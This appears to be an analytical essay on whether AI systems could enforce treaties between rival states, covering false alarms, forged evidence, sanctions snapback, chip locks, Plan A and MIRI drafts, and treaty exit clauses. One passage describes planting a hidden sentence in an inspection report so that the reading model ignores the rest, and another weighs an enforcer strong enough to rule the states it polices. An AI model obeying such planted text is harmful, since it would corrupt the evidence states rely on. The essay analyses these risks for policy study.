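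An automated enforcer could have made some of these checks faster than the officers did. The rule to compare a summary with the raw sensor data is simple, and after June 1980 Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to follow it under most conditions. Petrov's reasoning about motive would be harder to write down in advance. If a published rule ignored any attack of five missiles or fewer, a rival would also know how many it could fire.

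People can also mistake a real attack for something harmless. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and an officer who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and heading for Pearl Harbor.

### A possible breach that nobody has settled

One alarm from the same period concerned the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The United States had launched its Vela satellites to watch for such explosions, and on 22 September 1979 one of them recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a double flash, and Vela satellites had detected dozens of real tests this way.

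Analysts had reasons for doubt that did not appear in the alarm. The satellite's two light sensors disagreed about the brightness of the flash, and aircraft searching for radioactive debris found none. In 1980 a White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Other government scientists disagreed. Later researchers have pointed to underwater sounds recorded at the time and radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. Many of them suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help.

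Nobody had to decide within minutes what the flash was, and experts still disagree 47 years later. An enforcer with a 90-day deadline would have had to choose between ignoring what looked like a probable nuclear test and punishing a state for a flash that a meteoroid may have caused. If it had decided that the flash was a bomb, it would also have had to determine which state was responsible.

### Faking a signal and hiding one

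Besides making random errors, an automated enforcer could be deliberately deceived, and Patell and Guest point out that this deception can take two forms. To get past an active shield, which fires only when it detects an attack, an attacker has to hide the signs of the attack. To set off automatic degradation, which disables a violator's own assets, a rival has to fake signs of a violation.

Whether it is easier to block evidence or to fake it depends on the kind of evidence. If the enforcer relies on digitally signed messages, jamming the radio link may be easier than forging a message. With physical sensors such as radar and seismometers, Patell and Guest think it may be easier to create a false signal than to suppress a real one completely. Digitally signing the readings gives only limited protection, because a signature proves which seismometer sent a reading but not what shook the ground.

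States have hidden real activity from good sensors. In 1998 India prepared a series of nuclear tests without American intelligence noticing, partly by working at night and avoiding the times when satellites passed overhead.

The enforcer would also need a rule for what to do when a sensor stops reporting. If it assumes compliance, B can jam the sensor and then cheat. If it assumes a breach, A can jam the sensor to get B punished. Sending inspectors is safer, but it works only if they can arrive before B has finished cheating.

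Patell and Guest observe that each side will favour triggers it secretly knows how to fool. This is especially a problem when one set of sensors monitors both states, because A would like sensors that it can silence at home and set off in B's territory. B knows this, so it may reject a good sensor just because A proposed it.

Choosing sensors at random would help, though more against forged evidence than against hidden breaches. Suppose the treaty approves ten types of sensor and A secretly knows how to fool three of them. Each year the enforcer picks two types at random and reports a breach only if both detect one. A can frame B only if it can fool both, which has a 7 per cent chance. It can hide its own breach if it can fool at least one, which has a 53 per cent chance. Requiring both sensors to agree therefore protects innocent states from forged evidence but makes real breaches easier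 to conceal.

### Framing by a third party

The forger may be a state outside the treaty. This third state, C, might want A and B to fight, or might want the enforcer to cripple B. An automatic penalty would let C use A's power against B by producing a convincing fake.

Faked evidence has already implicated states in things they did not do. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. An enforcer that used that data to police an exclusion zone would have wrongly found Britain and the Netherlands in breach. Patell and Guest argue that a limit based on location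 is simple for a machine to apply, but this is true only if the machine gets the location from a source that is harder to fake than a ship's own broadcasts.

A forger can also choose when to act. The scholar Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. C would wait for such a coincidence, so a false-alarm rate measured in quiet years would be a poor guide to the risk of error at such a time.

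B's best defence would be to let inspectors see that nothing had happened. But an innocent state may refuse because it has other secrets at the site. Iraq had no weapons programme left to hide, yet its obstruction of inspectors helped bring about an invasion. C could exploit this by planting false evidence at whichever base B was least willing to open.

### Fabricated images and manipulated inputs

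AI has made some kinds of evidence easier to fake. In 2021 geographers at the University of Washington produced false satellite images that made neighbourhoods in Tacoma look like Seattle or Beijing. In May 2023 a fabricated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly moved the American stock market before local officials denied the story. Image generators have become much better since then.

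These examples would mostly threaten an enforcer that used public sources. An enforcer whose own satellites digitally signed each picture as they took it would be much harder to fool with a generated image. A forger would have to stage something for the satellites to photograph, such as inflatable launchers, which armies have used as decoys for decades.

A forger could also attack the model that reads the evidence. Language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, so a sentence hidden in an inspection report might lead a model to ignore the rest of the report. Tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that defences against hostile prompts have a poor record, though the tests did not involve treaty evidence. States could reduce the danger by having a simple program extract only the counts, dates and coordinates that the enforcer needs, but this would also remove the context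 a model needs to judge the harder clauses.

### What the safeguards would cost

The obvious remedy is to leave time for officials to review each alarm before the penalty applies. In the worked example, suppose they confirm half of the real alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones. The share of penalties that fall on a guilty state then rises from 15 to about 65 per cent. But B now faces only a 45 per cent chance of punishment if it cheats, so the penalty needed to deter it rises from about 0.24 to 0.45.

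That might be a good trade-off if the officials stay independent. But the reason for building the enforcer was that B would be much stronger tomorrow. If B could then frighten the officials into confirming only one real alarm in ten, the penalty would have to be about 2.3, which is more than everything the states are dividing. The commitment problem would return, because A would be relying on people B could intimidate.

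The parties could instead have the penalty take effect unless officials agree to stop it, much as UN sanctions on Iran were to return without a vote. B would then have to persuade enough officials to block the penalty, rather than just keep them from acting. But this rule would also make it harder to spare an innocent state the penalty after a false alarm.

Officials also need something to check the alarm against. Petrov had a report from the radar operators and his own doubts about the satellites. An official who sees only the enforcer's summary can do little more than approve it. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. An enforcer could follow the same principle by having one institution judge the evidence and another apply the penalty.

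A state planning to cheat could defeat the review by staging several false alarms, then breaking the treaty once officials had stopped taking the alarms seriously. Hart and Goldwater similarly worried that American crews might not have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

Waiting periods suit breaches that develop slowly. If B needs a year to build a forbidden data centre, A loses little by spending a month on inspections, and a slightly larger penalty can cancel what B gains in the meantime. But a submarine's missiles could land within minutes, and a cyberattack might be over before anyone had met to discuss it. In a sudden attack like these, any delay long enough to expose forged evidence would also give a real attacker time to finish.

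Penalties could also start small and grow. Patell and Guest suggest that a mechanism might lock assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, and that the parties could negotiate how long the lock lasts and how it fades. A wrongly accused state would eventually get its assets back. But locking B's air defences for a week is reversible only if nobody attacks that week, and a forger might fake the breach to make such an attack possible. Freezing money or suspending access to computing power would be a safer first penalty.

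Even a reversible step can alarm a rival. After the false alerts of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and start preparing too, and a US defence official would not rule it out. If two rival states each had an enforcer that treated the other's precautions as signs of a breach, one false alarm could set off a series of real responses.

An error does the least harm when the machine can only refuse orders. *Treaty-Following AI* describes its agents as a self-executing commitment. An agent that wrongly saw a breach would decline an order from its own government without punishing anyone. The government could then ask a tribunal to review the refusal or give the task to a person. During an attack, the delay from either step could be disastrous, and a state that expected such refusals would want to keep some weapons outside the agents' control.

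## What powers would the enforcer need, and who would grant them?

A correct finding has no effect on a state that can ignore it without consequence. In the two-period example, state B gains 0.2 by breaking its promise to state A, so the enforcer must be able to make B lose more than 0.2 or stop B from collecting the gain. The two states could grant the enforcer any of five powers, listed here from weakest to strongest.

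| Power | Whom it could deter | What it endangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a finding | A state that needs other countries' trust | The reputation of an innocent state |
| Triggering sanctions | A state that depends on foreign trade | The trade of every country that takes part |
| Locking computing power | A state whose plans need many AI chips | Hospitals, banks and factories that use the same chips |
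| Disabling a violator's assets | A state that cannot quickly replace them | That state's defence against a third country |
| Commanding weapons | Almost any state | The independence of all of them |

Even publishing a finding carries some danger. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding probably did not cause the attack, but a state that already wants to use force can cite a published finding as justification.

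### A punishment that needed no vote

The closest that states have come to self-executing sanctions is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions. But under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, if a participant reported "significant non-performance", the earlier sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran.

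The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, and the Council took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government enforced them. A new administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. Iran had by then accumulated a large stock of uranium enriched far beyond the deal's limit. The three governments offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which also won four votes.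 The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the three European governments' notification had no legal force because those governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October, the date originally set for Resolution 2231 to expire, Russia, China and Iran declared that it had expired along with all its restrictions. The European Union had already restored its own sanctions, but China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, did not recognise the UN sanctions.

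The trigger worked as its designers intended in 2025, but sanctions take effect only when customs officers stop ships and banks refuse payments, and both follow their own governments. A treaty-enforcing AI with power over sanctions would depend on the same officers and banks. Suppose B faces an official penalty of 0.24, roughly what the earlier example required. If countries with half of B's trade ignore the order, the penalty falls to 0.12 at most, and B breaks its promise. An AI might apply the snapback conditions more consistently than diplomats, but a government that dislikes the result could dispute the AI's interpretation as easily as Russia disputed the Europeans' right to act.

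### Chips that need permission

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a proposed way to lock computing power without relying on customs officers. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check each job before the chip ran it and block any that broke its rules or lacked a valid digital signature. The rules would be software, so the parties could revise them without making new chips, but the processor would accept a revision only if all the agreed parties had signed it.

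Who holds the power depends on the chips' default setting. If B's chips run until someone orders them to stop, B can try to block the order. If they stop unless they receive new permission signed by A every week, A can shut them down by refusing to sign, much as one permanent member of the UN Security Council could end Iran's sanctions relief by vetoing its continuation. A jointly built enforcer could hold the signing keys instead and renew permission for as long as it found B in compliance. Neither state could then withhold permission over an unrelated dispute, unless it had infiltrated the enforcer.

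The parties could also have the lock restrict a data centre without shutting it down completely. It might halve the centre's speed, or let existing models run but block the training of new ones. Aarne and Petrie, whom Patell and Guest cite, discuss using FlexHEGs to preserve an international balance of power when one country would otherwise pull far ahead in AI. Like the shared laboratory, this use would limit the shift in power itself.

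No such chips are in use, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might still need "several years" of development. After that, manufacturers would have to build it into new chips, and governments would have to replace, refit or account for the old ones. The enclosure would also have to withstand attack by a government that owned the machine. Even a perfect lock could stop only breaches that depend on locked chips, not an army crossing a border. A more effective lock would also be more dangerous, because cutting off computing power to a country that ran its economy on AI would be close to a blockade.

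The power to disable other assets, as in automatic degradation, goes further but has a similar limit, because B can build new weapons that lack the switch. The enforcer would need its own weapons, or allies who would use theirs, to act against a state that is prepared to do without whatever the enforcer can turn off.

### Two attempts to give an institution force

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a new UN commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines onward, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

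The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also refused to give up the veto on punishment. In 1946 most UN members sided with Washington, so the Soviet Union thought a majority vote was likely to be an American decision. Dean Acheson, a senior American official who had overseen the report Baruch built on, also disliked the punishment clause. He thought Moscow would read it as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance threatening the Soviet Union with war. The commission approved the plan's main ideas that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

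It is hard to know how much the veto mattered, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and might have rejected any plan that left the United States ahead during the transition. But even without the veto, the Council would have had no means of its own to punish a great power. If it had voted to punish the Soviet Union, the countries that voted in favor would have had to fight.

The UN was supposed to have its own forces. Under Article 43 of its Charter, members promised to make troops and facilities available to the Security Council through agreements they would negotiate as soon as possible. Military chiefs from the five permanent members began work on this in 1946. The Soviet Union wanted the five to supply forces of equal size and type, which would have limited each contribution to what the weakest could offer. The others wanted comparable rather than equal contributions,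 so that a naval power could send more ships and a land power more soldiers. The five also disagreed about where to base the forces and how soon to send them home after an operation.

The talks had stalled by 1948, and no state has signed an Article 43 agreement. When the Council has approved a war, as it did over Kuwait in 1990, it has authorised willing states to fight under their own commanders. Even the planned force could not have acted against a permanent member, since any of the five could veto its use.

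### Strong enough to enforce, too strong to control

An enforcer strong enough to defeat a great power could also rule it, but a great power could defy a weaker enforcer. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how severe this dilemma is. A's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.3, so suppose that A has 30 units of military strength, B has 70, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total strength involved. An enforcer with 40 units that fought beside A would raise A's chance to 0.5. Fighting would take away 0.1, so A could secure exactly the 0.4 it needs.

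| The enforcer's 40 units fight | Chance that the enforcer's side wins |
| --- | --- |
| Beside A, against B | 50% |
| Alone, against A | 57% |
| Alone, against B | 36% |
| Alone, against A and B together | 29% |

The enforcer only has to make up the difference in strength between the two states, which is less than their combined strength, so if both keep their armies they can probably resist it together. But A takes a large risk. Under these assumptions, whenever B is more than twice as strong as A, an enforcer strong enough to protect A could also defeat it. B also has a strong motive to capture the enforcer, because adding its 40 units to B's 70 would cut A's chance of winning to about 21 per cent. If the two states disarmed, as the most ambitious proposals suggest, nobody could resist the enforcer.

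The enforcer's strength must also keep up with B's. If B grew until it had 90 units and the other state had 10, the enforcer would need 80. Someone would have to supply the additional 40, and B would have strong reason to object.

One reply is to split the enforcer's powers, so that the AI system might only judge while several countries hold the forces and act on its rulings. Suppose four countries each contribute 10 of the 40 units, and each honours a ruling 80 per cent of the time. If their decisions are independent, all four will act only 41 per cent of the time. The split makes the enforcer less reliable, and this is largely why it is safer, since countries that can ignore a ruling can also refuse a tyrannical order.

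States could instead transfer power gradually, starting with the power to publish findings and adding control of chip locks or weapons as the enforcer earned trust. This would expose ordinary faults while they were still easy to correct. A would learn less about the danger it fears most, because an enforcer's good conduct while A can still overrule it is weak evidence of how it would behave once A could not. In the example, the enforcer becomes A's equal at 30 units, but A is not fully protected until the enforcer has 40, so A would have to pass the point of greatest danger before getting the protection it wanted. B could support every early step and then stop the process once it had grown strong enough not to need a deal.

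Denial is more promising, because an enforcer that refuses permission for a forbidden training run does not have to defeat the country that requested it. If tomorrow's prize were oil revenue, the enforcer could control an account abroad that paid A its 40 per cent before B received anything. B could still stop selling the oil or seize the account's contents, but it could not keep A's share by declining to pay. Denial suits things that must pass through a point the enforcer can control, such as payments or computing jobs, but there may be no such point for a disputed province that B's army can reach by road.

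### Plan A: each rival holds the other's switch

The most detailed recent plans leave the use of force to humans. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would agree to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, but AI research would be public.

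In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo explained how the deal would enforce itself. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either power could then seize or destroy its rival's machines without bombing the rival's homeland. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

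The arrangement avoids the dispute over vetoes that divided Washington and Moscow in 1946, because neither state needs anyone's vote to punish the other. But punishment would also hurt the state that imposed it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops the first attack. Here, the same fear would discourage the punishment, because China, for example, would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed American ones.

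Punishing an American breach might also leave China further behind. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage that the other cannot destroy, and the United States has 80 per cent of these while China has 8 per cent. China could therefore go from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which Forethought thinks would amount to most of the physical economy.

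Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and regards that as an advantage. He does not want governments to destroy each other's computers over a tariff, so he wants a punishment they would use only to stop a greater danger. He also concedes that other governments might hold back if an American company claimed to have found a safe route to superintelligence and was probably right, and that they would then have to hope it was.

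Governments would need some way to settle lesser disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company develops a method that American regulators consider unsafe but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees to a mutual ban. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that a treaty is supposed to replace such contests with a procedure. It also warns that a state could use the switch for other purposes. For example, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's. A reply from the Plan A side says that its authors debated how much structure to impose, and that openness with a loose structure would still be better than the present situation.

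Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that placing data centres within a rival's reach could tempt each side to act first in a crisis or on a false alarm. Nuclear submarines can survive a surprise attack and retaliate later, so their owners can wait, but these data centres are deliberately exposed. Friedman also cites *AI 2040*'s own estimate that the deal would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

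### MIRI: a council without an army

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that takes a more traditional approach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and create an agency to monitor AI chips. A council made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members would oversee the agency. The council would decide most questions by majority, and no member would have a veto. It could order a violator to hand over its AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

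The council would have no forces. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act on its own, including by sabotage or military strikes. It would have to limit the action to removing the threat and publish its reasons. The council would review the action afterwards. The parties would agree in advance not to retaliate against a properly conducted action or treat it as aggression.

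This would make it easier to punish a small country than a nuclear power. A government is unlikely to accept that an attack on its data centres was not provocative just because a treaty defines it that way. The review would also come too late to spare an innocent country. Baruch's majority vote would return, but any state willing to fight could still decide to do so.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, proposes a version in which the council starts with only the United States and China. This reflects where power lies, but neither member could outvote the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones, for which they rely on diplomacy and sanctions, then on unspecified means of disrupting the work.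 They say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's main doubt about plans to stop AI development altogether is that they would not last, and he guesses that Plan A would be more feasible and stable.

### What a machine would change

An AI enforcer could remove doubt about whether anyone would respond to a violation. Forethought suggests that, as the stakes rise, the parties might program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a violation without asking a human. In the earlier example of an aggressive government, dominance was worth 10 and the penalty for seizing it was 12, so the penalty deters only if the government thinks it has at least an 83 per cent chance of suffering it. The government might think the chance is lower if its rival would lose most of its own economy by responding, but a machine with no economy to protect might convince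 it otherwise.

Reluctance to carry out Plan A's threat weakens it, but also protects the parties from false alarms. If an enforcer wrongly reported a breach in 5 per cent of years and always acted on the report, it would have a 40 per cent chance of destroying an innocent country's data centres within a decade. If the error rate were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 1 per cent, but nobody could confirm such a low rate before relying on it.

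The machine would also need something definite to detect. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a research project had become an intelligence explosion. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations is better suited to automation, although a company could stay just below it. The MIRI draft already contains one rule that resembles an automatic lock. If inspectors cannot establish that chips are complying, the owner must switch them off. An enforcer with control of the chips could apply that rule itself and switch them back on if it had made a mistake.

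Bombing would be irreversible and would require the consent of more than the two rivals. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who gets to destroy what, since a host country would gain some power over the machines on its soil. If the bombing were automated, Mongolia and Canada, as hosts, would also have to accept weapons that no government could call off, aimed at sites inside their borders.

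## What happens when circumstances change?

A commitment that still binds state B after B has grown strong will also bind B if the commitment turns out to be a mistake. Weapons that no government can call off are an extreme case. A more common one would be a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train an AI model. Ten years later, better training methods might produce dangerous systems well below the cap, or better safeguards might make the cap unnecessary. Officials can quietly stop applying an outdated rule, but an enforcer designed to withstand political pressure would keep applying it.

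### How treaties bend now

Governments can amend or end a treaty if all the parties agree, and vague wording gives them some flexibility in applying it without an amendment. Many treaties also let a state leave on its own after giving notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adds some exceptions. One state can suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other commits a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A state can also leave if something indispensable to the treaty, such as a dam, has permanently disappeared.

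The broadest exception covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. A state cannot use this exception if the treaty sets a boundary or if the state's own breach caused the change.

The leading case on these exceptions shows how narrow they are. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, largely because it feared environmental damage, and on 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it was ending the treaty. It cited the fall of communism, the project's worsening economics, new environmental knowledge and Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the river on its own.

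In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Hungary's notice of termination had not ended the treaty. Communism had not been an essential basis for an agreement about energy, shipping and flood control. Environmental knowledge had advanced, but the treaty already had clauses for taking new knowledge into account. Czechoslovakia did break the treaty by diverting the river, but not until October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. The Court found that both sides had acted unlawfully and told them to negotiate under the treaty, even though neither had followed it for years.

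Such a narrow reading would help state A in the two-period example. A and B signed because they expected B to grow stronger, so B could hardly claim that its growth was unforeseen. But an enforcer might still have to decide whether an unexpected invention had radically changed the deal, and the law has no formula for that.

### How often states leave

Because the exceptions are so narrow, negotiators often write their own. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security treaties did. The most common clauses require six or twelve months' notice. Treaties that addressed a commitment problem tended to make states wait longer before they could leave, as one would expect if negotiators understood the problem.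 In earlier work, Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they are unsure how it will turn out.

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and concluded that leaving is an infrequent but normal part of treaty practice. The total overstates how fragile treaties are, because only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the study had lost any members, and some of the departing states were replacing an old treaty with a newer one.

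If a state needs only temporary relief, an escape clause lets it suspend some obligations without leaving the treaty. In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and to keep. A government knows that a struggling industry may one day demand protection from imports, but not when. Without an escape clause, it might refuse to sign, or sign and then break the agreement when the pressure came. With one, it can accept a penalty, protect the industry for a while and then return to full compliance. The penalty has to be large enough to discourage routine use but small enough that a government in real trouble would rather accept it than break the agreement.

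### The INF Treaty and New START

Arms control treaties commonly let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state usually has to explain what those events were, but as Helfer notes, it alone judges whether they justify leaving.

The United States used such a clause to leave the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It had accused Russia since 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kinds of missile. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile the treaty would have banned. MIRI cites the case in the notes to its draft treaty as an example of how a treaty of unlimited duration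 can end.

A treaty-following AI would not have kept the INF Treaty in force, because the American withdrawal was lawful. After the notice period, both countries' AI agents could have helped build the missiles the treaty had banned. An AI can hold a state to a treaty only while the treaty binds that state. If B could leave on six months' notice, A could count on its 0.4 for six months.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. They did so in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Two years later Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for a suspension of this kind, and the United States called the move legally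 invalid. President Putin later offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

In both cases, relations between the parties had deteriorated long before the treaty ended. A stricter exit clause might have preserved the limits, but it might also have held one side to a deal it believed the other had already broken.

### What rigidity is worth

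Suppose a deal is worth 1 a year to each of two states. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a shock that permanently turns this gain into a loss of L a year for both. The deal is irrevocable, so the states cannot end it even by mutual agreement.

The chance that no shock has occurred by the end of year t is 0.95ᵗ. Adding these chances over 20 years gives an average of 12.2 good years and 7.8 bad ones, so the deal is worth 12.2 − 7.8L to each side.

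Now suppose either state can leave. The deal ends as soon as a shock arrives, so both states avoid the losses. But there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that one of them will leave simply because it sees an advantage. The deal survives each year with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and over 20 years it is worth about 5.6.

The irrevocable deal is therefore better only if L is below about 0.84, so a bad year must hurt less than a good year helps. If L is above about 1.56, the irrevocable deal is worse than no deal.

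These results depend on how common opportunism is. If the yearly chance of opportunistic exit were 2 per cent instead of 10, the deal with an exit clause would be worth 10.3, and the rigid deal would be better only if L were below about 0.25. The example also assumes that ending a deal is harmless. In the two-period example, A would attack if B could leave the deal, so both would have reason to accept more rigidity than these figures imply. But a rule that nobody can reopen might give one side a permanent advantage.

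### Code that was supposed to be final

People who can build a system meant to be irrevocable could probably also stop it. The best-known test came from Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments in a digital currency called ether and runs programs that control some of the money. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, a fund managed by such a program. Under the fund's published terms, the code was final and overrode any description of what it did.

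That June, someone exploited a flaw that let them withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took about a third of the fund. Read literally, the terms arguably allowed this. But the program held the withdrawn money for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money into an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the money.

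The program had not failed or changed its own rules, but it depended on thousands of people to run the network, and most of them decided to run a different version. A treaty enforcer would depend in the same way on whoever supplied its electricity, guarded its machines and obeyed its orders. If both governments wanted to override it, they could switch it off unless it was strong enough to resist them.

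Overrides are not always easy, however. In November 2017 a fault in another program froze about 500,000 ether, worth more than the DAO attacker had taken, and Ethereum's users declined to rescue it. How hard a commitment is to revoke depends on how many people would have to agree to the change and how badly they want it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that treaty-following agents could make a state's promise to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable", but the experience of The DAO suggests that such a promise could still be reversed if enough people wanted to reverse it.

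### Designs between the extremes

The worked example can also accommodate some compromises.

| Arrangement | Average value over 20 years | If L is 0.5 | If L is 1 | If L is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can end the deal | 12.2 − 7.8L | 8.3 | 4.4 | −3.4 |
| Either state can leave at any time | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| The deal runs for five-year terms, and both must agree to renew it | 7.6 − 1.2L | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
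| A panel must approve any exit | 10.3 − 0.7L | 9.9 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Both states must agree to end the deal | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The last row describes amendment by joint keys, where the enforcer, like a FlexHEG chip, would accept a change to its rules only if both states had signed it with their keys. This method does so well in the table because the shock hurts both states, which makes them both want to end the deal at the same time.

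A shock that hurts only B is harder to handle. Suppose the deal has ten years left, B now loses 2 a year, and A still gains 1. B would pay up to 20 to end the deal, and A should accept anything above 10. They can therefore agree, though A may hold out for nearly 20. If B loses only 0.5 a year, it will offer no more than 5, and A will refuse. The deal then continues, which is better for the two states combined, though B may disagree.

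Joint keys also need a rule for who inherits a key when the state holding it ceases to exist. Czechoslovakia broke up seven months after Hungary's notice, and the Court held that Slovakia had inherited the treaty. If an enforcer had required Czechoslovakia's key to change its rules, and no state had inherited that key, nobody could have changed them.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, any party can block an amendment to the main articles, but a majority of the council can change technical limits such as the cap on training. In an emergency, the agency's head can change these limits immediately for 30 days. These rules would work well for updating an outdated cap. They would also let a majority tighten the limits on a state that had agreed only to the original ones, which might make a powerful state reluctant to sign.

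Expiry dates limit how long a bad deal can last. The table assumes that a state tempted to leave waits until the five-year term ends and then refuses to renew. On that assumption, five-year terms do better than either extreme when L is between about 0.7 and 1.6. A treaty with an expiry date does little to solve a commitment problem unless its term outlasts the shift in power, because B can wait for it to expire.

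An exit fee discourages opportunists without trapping a state that has a good reason to leave. Ideally, the fee would equal what the other state loses. Suppose the treaty has ten years left and the fee is 10. State B would leave if staying would cost it 2 a year, or 20 in total, but not if staying would cost it 0.5 a year, or 5 in total.

Experience with fees is discouraging. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause was supposed to compensate the countries it harmed or accept retaliation. Members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role. An enforcer that held a deposit could collect the fee more reliably. MIRI's draft sets very demanding conditions for leaving. A departing state would give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender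 or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. The treaty's central prohibition would still bind that state, because the draft's provision for military strikes would continue to apply to it, but the state would no longer be subject to the treaty's procedures.

Trade rules came to rely more on review. A country had to show that its situation met certain conditions, and others could challenge its claim before a panel. When the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002, other countries challenged them and won, and the United States lifted the tariffs the following year.

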